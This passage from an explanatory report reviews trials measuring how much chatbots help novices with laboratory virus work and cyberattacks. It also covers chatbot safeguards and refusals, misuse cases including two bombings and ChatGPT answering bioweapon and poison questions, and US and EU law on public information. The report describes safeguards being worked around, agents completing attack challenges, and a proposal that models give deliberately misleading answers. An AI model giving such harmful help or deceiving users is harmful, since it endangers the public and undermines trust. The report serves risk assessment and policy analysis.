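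Whatever explains these results, the complete plans were still flawed. RAND's graders found no satisfactory plan, and every protocol in Anthropic's virus trial contained at least two errors that would have ruined it. Gains were largest on questions with short, definite answers, and smaller and less certain on complete plans. A person attempting something difficult would have to get a complete plan right and then carry it out, and a missing step would make the experiment fail rather than just lower a score.

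## Trials of carrying tasks out

A few trials have asked people to carry out the tasks, either in a biology laboratory or on practice computers. Participants succeed only if the cells grow or the attack works. The gains from chatbots have been smaller and less certain in these trials than those Zhang and colleagues measured in written tests.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study from December 2025 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The participants were ten employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. Five had ChatGPT (the o1 model) and the internet, and five had only the internet. Their task, a common one in biology, was to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. It took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. Anyone who failed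 could try once more.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, and one of the five without it did. Most of that difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with ChatGPT passed but one of the four people remaining in the other group did. After second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group.

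With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the first attempt about half the time. The organisers also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting another question for ChatGPT. This gave people without a chatbot some of the help a chatbot is supposed to provide, and helped the others use theirs better. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how much, if at all, chatbots help.

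While preparing the study, the researchers let volunteers in the lab use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers also found the video and voice distracting and mostly went back to reading. The o1 model with its "deep research" mode seemed to solve the problem of invented buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

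### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues had 15 times as many participants. During the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About four in five were undergraduates. On a questionnaire about laboratory experience, both groups averaged 5 or less out of 30.

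The participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the RNA in a sample. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the organisers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that their products did not combine into something hazardous. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as time allowed.

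The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is too small to be evidence that LLMs made people worse at the tasks, because two more finishers in the LLM group would have reversed it.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

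| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, at 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025).

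These p-values are weaker evidence than they look. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can only detect a benefit from LLMs. The more usual two-sided test would put the second p-value at about 0.05. They also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would reach significance by luck. But people with LLMs grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. It would be inaccurate to report no difference, though these results come from the same people and the same task, so they don't confirm one another independently.

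A modest real gain on this task is the likeliest explanation.

### Getting further without finishing

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the LLM group than of the comparison group reached each of these steps except the last step of assembling DNA, so the LLM group was ahead on 21 of 22. (The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.)

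The LLM group's lead in 21 of 22 counts is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent. Someone who never starts a task is missing from all its later steps, so an early lead carries through to the later counts. An analysis that took this into account put the probability that LLMs helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Some of the steps are also weak evidence of progress by themselves. In the DNA task, people with LLMs made their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but they were no quicker to request the right materials.

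Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounts for differences in ability between participants and uses results from all the tasks to improve estimates for those with few successes. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to LLMs multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that LLMs help at all at about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even an effect at the top of that range would raise the share of novices who finish from one in 15 to less than one in six.

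The researchers turned to this analysis because there were too few successes for the planned tests, so its results deserve some caution. But it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four finishers with five, and it is the better measure of how much the models helped.

The planned comparison had low statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. The organisers chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough formula for trial size, detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each arm, four times as many as took part.

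### What forecasters had expected

The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks.

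Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters made the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%. However, the virologists expected success to rise only 1.3-fold, which is close to the later pooled estimate, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do with any tool. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

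This result matters for evidence that relies on expert opinion, because virologists who read a chatbot's answer and judge that a novice could use it may overestimate novices' ability.

The survey also asked about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 5% of the internet-only group did, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently considered such trials relevant but thought most of the risk depends on other things.

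### Attacks on practice computers

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial in cybersecurity, where the gap between getting advice and acting on it is smaller than in laboratory work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three "attack chains", each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills. Half had AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

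Most of the estimated effects for complete attack chains were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about how much AI helps.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more. If 10% to 50% of people would succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 70 to 120 people in each arm to detect an 18-point gain reliably. This trial had about 78 in each arm, only some of them novices.

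If the difference is real, it counts against the argument that trained people benefit from a better model before novices do. But technical participants may have had less room to improve on an easy task.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because AI may have enabled some weaker participants to finish. If so, the comparison is partly between weaker participants with AI and stronger ones without it.

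Chatbots helped most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Similarly, more people with LLMs started the tasks in the laboratory trial. Such help makes an attempt by someone with harmful intentions more likely, though it may not make the hardest part easier. Chatbots refused some requests in the cyber trial, so the results understate what the same models could have done without refusals.

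An earlier study by Meta found much the same. In 2024 the company set hacking challenges for 62 of its employees, half of them novices, and reported that access to its Llama 3 model did not significantly improve their performance. This was despite a possible advantage from practice, since everyone worked with the internet alone first and had the model only for a second challenge.

### Why the advantage shrinks in practice

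Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were about three and a half times as accurate on written questions when they used LLMs. In the laboratory, the pooled estimate was 1.4. What to expect from newer models depends on which explanation for this gap is correct.

Small samples explain the lack of statistical significance, so we would expect a larger trial, even with the models of 2025, to find a modest benefit. But they don't explain why the estimated effect was so much smaller than in the written tasks. Even the upper end of the pooled interval, 2.62, is below the written result. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differed, but a larger sample alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

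Another explanation is tacit knowledge, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. This has some support from participants in both groups, who named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. However, participants with LLMs had several models to choose from, which may have divided their votes, and they used LLMs more often than any single website.

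The results for the separate tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half the novices managed it with the internet alone, and LLMs helped most clearly on this task. Hong and colleagues say the internet-only success rate was much higher than they had anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when they planned the trial. Assembling DNA involves more planning on a computer, which should suit an LLM, but the LLM group did slightly worse at it. The cyber trial required no manual skill, and most people still failed the harder chains.

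If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, newer models will give novices little extra help in the laboratory until the models can demonstrate a technique or watch someone attempt it. The Los Alamos volunteers' experience with video suggests that this is harder than one might expect.

Wrong answers explain the DNA result better. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. Before the practical part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method. According to the original coding, 56 people in the LLM group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so most appeared to have failed during the practical part.

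But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct. In their last attempt, 27 people in the LLM group used the wrong components, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice at this stage, which a novice would have struggled to spot.

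If all 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials had reached the bench with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% for the internet-only group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. People who relied on search may have chosen wrongly just as often, so these figures don't show that the chatbots caused more mistakes than search did.

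If wrong answers were the main problem, better models should give similar novices more help, especially in tasks like assembling DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. That is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, though novices would still have to do the practical work even with correct advice.

The last explanation is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. Some hardly used their LLMs, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. A novice's unclear question can therefore cause a wrong answer, so the two explanations overlap.

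People who used LLMs more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The estimate favoured heavier users but was imprecise, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were a better predictor. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost twice the odds of success.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration.

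If the main problem is that people fail to draw out the help a model can give, uplift should grow as they gain experience, even with the same model. It should also grow when models ask for missing information or do more of the work themselves.

### Tests of newer models

RAND has tested newer models on the same cyber challenges, but without a new group of participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer and respond to the results. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real cybersecurity knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process stopped responding.

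The people in the original trial had up to eight hours, and almost none of them completed the harder challenges, even with 2025 chatbots. The change is therefore large, and it weakens the argument that the information was already public. Unskilled attackers could always read about known software flaws, but according to Sperisen and colleagues, they needed a more skilled programmer to write the code to exploit them. An agent can now write and run that code on request.

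Even so, this was not an uplift trial. No novices took part, so the claim that anyone who can install the software could do the same is an inference, although a reasonable one. No one was defending the target systems, and defenders can use AI too. In one case a model used progress that another model had already made on the target, so not every success was independent. The test also cannot show whether the improvement came from better models or from letting the model act instead of advising a person, because both changed at once.

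In biology, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published by early November 2026. The available tests used models working alone. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what the researchers should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one.

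Given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, which suggests that elicitation still matters with the newest models. However, the benchmark is a company's own, and an agent's choice may be good even if it differs from the laboratory's. The agents also had to choose the next experiment in original research, which is harder than following an established method, as the novices in the trial had to do.

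OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI says everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built on published figures may miss. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

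Forecasters expect only slow improvement. After seeing the results of the 2025 trial, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted that 7% of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many participants had started lab work with an unworkable plan. They had greatly overestimated the 2025 models and may have overcorrected.

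## Safeguards and recorded misuse

A search engine mostly returns whatever it has indexed, whoever is asking. A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse, add filters that block certain answers, and suspend users whose questions look like preparation for a crime. If these safeguards worked perfectly, people looking for restricted information would get no more from a chatbot than from search, even if the model could otherwise tell them more than any expert could.

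Safeguards can't work perfectly, partly because harmless and harmful users ask many of the same questions. A medical student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects the body, so a model that refused more poisoners would also refuse more students. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The models may still answer neutral questions asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

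A refusal removes the chatbot's advantage over search only if it comes before the chatbot gives the useful information, which may be a single search term such as "thermal fuse".

### Safeguards on or off

The main trials differed in whether participants faced these safeguards:

| Trial | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 (attack plans on paper) | On |
| OpenAI, 2024, students | On |
| OpenAI, 2024, experts | Off (a research version that did not refuse) |
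| Anthropic, 2026 (virus protocols with Mythos Preview) | Off (a version trained without refusals) |
| Zhang and colleagues (written and computer tasks) | On |
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory tasks) | Safety classifiers off |
| Aguirre and colleagues (attacks on practice computers) | On |

The entry for the laboratory trial means only that the classifiers were switched off. That doesn't undo a model's training to refuse, so participants may still have had some requests refused.

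A trial with safeguards off measures how much help a model could give if nothing held it back. Developers need to know this when they decide how strong the safeguards must be, because safeguards may fail. A trial with safeguards on measures how much help ordinary users get today, but it can understate what the model is able to do. In RAND's trial, for example, one model refused many of the detailed questions, so the trial can't show that the models of 2023 were incapable of giving useful help.

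A single trial could measure both. It would give one group search only, another group search and the public chatbot, and a third group search and the same chatbot without safeguards. Suppose 10% of the first group succeeded, 14% of the second and 25% of the third. The model would be capable of 15 percentage points of uplift over search. The public would get four of those points, and the safeguards would prevent the other 11. None of the trials in the table did this. OpenAI came closest, but it gave the version without refusals only to its experts.

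Even a trial that keeps safeguards on doesn't test the effect of account monitoring. Participants know that the organisers approve of their questions, so they have no reason to fear a ban or a visit from the police. Zhang and colleagues' participants also used most of the models through the researchers' platform, where a developer would probably have had trouble singling out one suspicious person. An attacker has to consider that the company may read the conversation. Search engines keep records too, and police have long used them as evidence, but a long conversation usually reveals more about someone's purpose than a few keywords do.

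Trials also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A model may help with a harmless virus or a practice computer but refuse to help with a real pathogen or a company's network. If so, these trials understate how much safeguards would limit help with a real attack.

### How often people met refusals

In the cyber trial, half of the roughly 78 participants with AI access (about 39) met refusals, and 40% of those (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. The lost time matters in a trial that lasts a few hours, but much less in a crime that someone plans over months. The number of follow-ups doesn't show how many people gave up or how good the eventual answers were.

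Refusals probably stop casual users more often than determined ones. If 90 out of 100 people give up after a refusal, the 10 who continue may include everyone who was seriously planning an attack. However, some people commit crimes on impulse, and even a short delay may stop a few of them.

In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues solved the same challenges by giving plain instructions to publicly available AI agents, so the agents' safeguards evidently didn't prevent this. This is limited evidence of a failure, because security students routinely practise on such challenges and there is good reason for a model to help them. The result still suggests that the 2025 refusal figures may not apply to newer products.

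Zhang and colleagues give a more alarming figure. Their abstract states that 89.6% of participants with LLMs "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The main text says, more carefully, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. The difference matters because the researchers did not ask about refusals directly. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections, prompted by questions such as when the LLM had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. An LLM read these notes and labelled the ones that described a struggle with safety filters. It applied this label in 10.4% of cases, and the other 89.6% became the reported figure.

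The participants who gave no indication of difficulty include people who got past the safeguards easily, people who never asked anything a model would refuse, people who went back to ordinary search after a refusal, and people who didn't think a refusal was worth mentioning. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of its 100 users, and none of the 50 gets past the safeguards. If only ten of them mention the refusal, 90% of the participants have given no indication of difficulty, even though the safeguards worked every time. To measure a success rate, researchers would have to count the requests that the safeguards were meant to block, and how many of those ended in a correct and useful answer.

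The labels also look unreliable. The labelling LLM applied a separate label, for refusals, in 24.7% of cases with LLM access and 22.1% of cases without it, although participants without an LLM had nothing that could refuse them. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, so some may have been recalling other tasks, but a good measure of refusals should still show a much larger gap.

The 89.6% also cannot be a share of individual people. The study had 57 participants, so one person would make up at least 1.75% of any group, but two of the percentages published for the LLM condition differ by only 1.3 points. All the percentages for that condition fit a total of 77, which may count each person once for every test they took. If so, 69 of the 77 records showed no sign of difficulty, and one person could account for several of them.

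The test scores are better evidence that safeguards still allowed much of the help, because novices did far better with these models than with search alone. But many of the test questions covered ordinary laboratory problems that may not have warranted refusal. When the researchers gave four models the virology design task directly, two refused most or all of the prompts. The safeguards could therefore be strict on some tasks and have little effect on others, and an average over all the tests would hide this difference.

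Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter people better than refusals, because users recognise a refusal and look for help elsewhere. Their trial did not assign people to one or the other, so this remains a hypothesis. The policy would also be troubling, because a developer that can't reliably tell an attacker from a vaccine researcher would deceive both, and the researcher might lose weeks to a false answer.

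Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, points out that people can sometimes defeat safeguards and can remove them from open-weight models. He guesses that uncensored versions of the most worrying models of 2026 may be about two years away, but adds that methods of protecting safeguards are also improving. If he is right, a trial with safeguards off roughly shows how much help a determined person could get a few years later.

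### Two bombings

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, killed himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck, which exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information publicly available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

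Both statements can be true, because the sheriff was describing what Livelsberger used and OpenAI was describing what anyone could have found. To show uplift, someone would have to know what Livelsberger would have done without the chatbot. He might have found the same facts by searching for another hour, or known them from his military career, or given up. OpenAI's reply makes the first possibility more plausible but doesn't rule out the others. OpenAI gave a similar answer about the man in India whose case The Star reported.

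In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said that records from an AI chat application showed he had researched explosives. They did not name the application, so no company gave its own account of the answers. Prosecutors charged another man, whom they accused of supplying materials and experimenting with Bartkus at his home.

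Bartkus had an accomplice, which makes the chatbot's contribution even harder to isolate. If the accomplice already knew what Bartkus learned from the chatbot, it may have added nothing. It could equally have answered a question that neither man could answer. Bartkus's use of a chatbot before he built a bomb is consistent with both possibilities.

Cases like these also come to light selectively. A bomber's use of a chatbot is more likely to make the news than a bomber's use of a search engine. People whom a chatbot refused or misled may never attempt an attack, in which case nobody investigates them. Even a long list of attackers who used chatbots therefore can't show whether chatbot users succeed more often than other people.

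### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal investigated a larger group of users, focusing mainly on what they asked ChatGPT and how it answered. The Journal published the investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). It reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

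Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", in the Journal's words. Employees said a high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn.

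OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the police, and no US law required it to do so. The company said it tells the police when it considers a danger credible and real. It also told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse such requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. According to the South Korean outlet Herald Business, a spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger".

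The suspensions show that monitoring can catch people whom refusals did not stop. But some of these users had received detailed answers before they lost their accounts. A suspension may still prevent follow-up questions, which would matter most if chatbots help most with troubleshooting.

Several hundred people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but that count includes only those whose questions were discovered, and it is unclear how many of them meant harm. CybersecAsia notes that it was also unclear whether people who made similar attempts with other companies' chatbots had malicious intent or were testing the systems. A novelist researching a poisoning might also ask questions that look alarming.

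Like the April 2026 transcripts, the experts' judgements don't show whether a search would have turned up equally clear guides. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to similar people who have only a search engine, then asking the same experts to grade the results without knowing their source. They would have to replace the most dangerous questions with harmless substitutes.

According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers responded to the April transcripts by saying that many of the tests had used earlier models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious prompts. This may be true, but confirming it would require independent testers to put the same questions to the current products. The testers would also need to check that the models still answer the medical students.

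### Advice, encouragement and a missing comparison

Pearl describes another case, which the New York Times reported in July 2026. Members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for an attack. Pearl argues that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much.

His comparison is the right one, but he is guessing at the result. The fighters would still have had to think of looking for the book, get hold of it, and work out which parts applied to their motorcycles. A chatbot might have saved them that work, or they might have managed just as well with the book or a mechanic. Pearl also mentions that they practised a great deal, which no source of advice could have done for them.

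He observes that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given to people with harmful aims has been general advice and encouragement. Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can tell someone that their plan is good, but none of the trials measured whether this makes people more likely to act. Aguirre and colleagues come closest, suggesting that AI may have given novices some of the motivation to continue. If encouragement matters, replying that the information was already public overlooks part of what the chatbot contributed, and a filter that looks only for dangerous facts would miss it too.

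Individual cases would be more informative if investigators published the order in which a suspect used different sources. Suppose a suspect's records show three weeks of searching about one problem, then a chatbot's answer, and then a working solution the same afternoon. That would be reasonable evidence that the chatbot helped, though the suspect might soon have solved the problem without it. If the records instead showed that the suspect first found the answer on a web page and asked the chatbot only to confirm it, the evidence of uplift would be much weaker.

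## How rules treat information that is already public

American courts and legislators argued about dangerous public information decades before chatbots existed. They gave public availability different weight when deciding whether to stop a publication, whether to punish someone who helps a criminal, and which risks a company must assess before releasing a product.

### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

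In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the US Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The department replied that parts of the article were secret, and the government went to court to stop publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction.

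The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same data in public sources. The government answered that much of the data was not public. It also claimed the power to censor public information if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

Warren was sympathetic to this argument about assembly. He wrote that Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. His example was G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The answer was available to anyone who bought the magazine, but very few readers could have done the calculation.

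Warren also accepted a version of the argument about skill. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it could let a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and build one faster. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a seemingly elementary idea out of an equation, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. In his view, information could be dangerous if it saved time, even if the reader still had most of the work to do.

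However, the case is a weak precedent for the argument about assembly. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so he did not have to decide whether assembling public facts would have been enough. He also relied on a statute specific to nuclear weapons and on what he called the "disparity of risk" between a mistaken injunction, which a court can correct later, and a nuclear war, which nobody can undo. Few kinds of restricted information carry a risk that large.

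The injunction did not last. A later ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) describes the magazine's argument that the key concepts had since become public and that "the secret is out". According to Middle Tennessee State University, other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether the government may restrict a collection of public facts. The outcome does support the sceptics on one point: suppressing Morland's article was no use once other publications carried essentially the same content.

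### Public bomb manuals and a law about intent

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, members of Congress wanted to restrict bomb-making instructions but could not agree on a law, so they ordered a study. The U.S. Department of Justice delivered its *1997 report on the availability of bombmaking information* that April. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. The department concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them.

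The department had more trouble showing what difference the instructions made. Investigators had often found manuals in suspects' homes, and in some cases suspects had clearly followed them. Bombing incidents in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI had not compared that rise with the spread of the manuals. The department admitted it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, the manuals had caused. Investigators have the same trouble showing what difference ChatGPT made to attackers who used it.

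The department distinguished publishing information from helping someone commit a crime. It thought a ban on publishing bomb manuals would almost certainly be unconstitutional. It relied mainly on *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the Supreme Court sided with a newspaper that had named a rape victim. Under that decision, the government can punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information only with a measure narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order. A ban on one manual would hardly serve such an interest, because readers could still find the same facts in encyclopedias, which nobody in Congress wanted to ban.

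The department used a bank's blueprint to explain why helping a particular person is different. An architecture professor with no criminal purpose can give the blueprint to students because it is publicly available. Someone who hands it over to help with a robbery is an accomplice if the robbery takes place, even if the blueprint came from a textbook or city hall.

Congress passed a law along these lines in August 1999. Section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2017) makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction in two situations:

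- The person giving the information intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence.
- The person giving it knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

Neither offence has an exception for information that is already public. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) puts the maximum prison sentence at 20 years.

A search engine is more like the publisher in this scheme because it offers everyone the same pages, while a chatbot that responds to one person's description of a problem is more like someone handing over the blueprint. But the law depends on what the helper intends or knows, and a chatbot's developer rarely knows anything about the user's plans. The Congressional Research Service notes that "any person" in the statute includes companies, so a developer could in principle commit the offence. Congress had no reason in 1999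 to consider whether an automatic flag amounts to knowledge, as when a developer's monitoring system flags a user who has described a planned attack and the chatbot goes on answering.

A law about intent therefore does little to control a product with millions of users the developer will never meet. Recent AI laws instead require developers to assess risks in advance, so their drafters had to decide whether public information counts towards those risks.

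### California's exclusion

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

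The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as the one behind a chatbot). The exclusion reduces what a developer has to assess and report, but it doesn't permit or forbid any particular answer. It covers only information, so it would not exclude the risk of an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack by itself.

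The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from defending its chatbot by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. It is less clear how they apply to web pages written using AI. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, either the forum or the model might count as the source. If the forum counts, developers could point to more public information every time somebody posted a chatbot's answer.

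Legislators added the exclusion by amendment. The California Legislature's floor analysis describes it as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source", and a California State Assembly analysis repeats the bill's own wording, which also includes the word "form".

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's exclusion word for word, including the phrase about sources other than a foundation model. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the eventual compromise adopted much of California's wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law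 firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The law firm Davis Polk describes New York's exclusion as covering information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", but leaves out the statute's stricter condition about the form of that information. A reader of this summary would conclude that it is enough for a fact to appear anywhere on the web, which is the simplest version of the availability argument.

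The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. The code's description of these risks includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, and makes no exception for public information. Under that wording, a chatbot that used only public facts could still pose the risk if it made them much easier to use. The American exclusion is instead based on whether information is available, though the word "form" qualifies this.

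### Twenty pages and one plan

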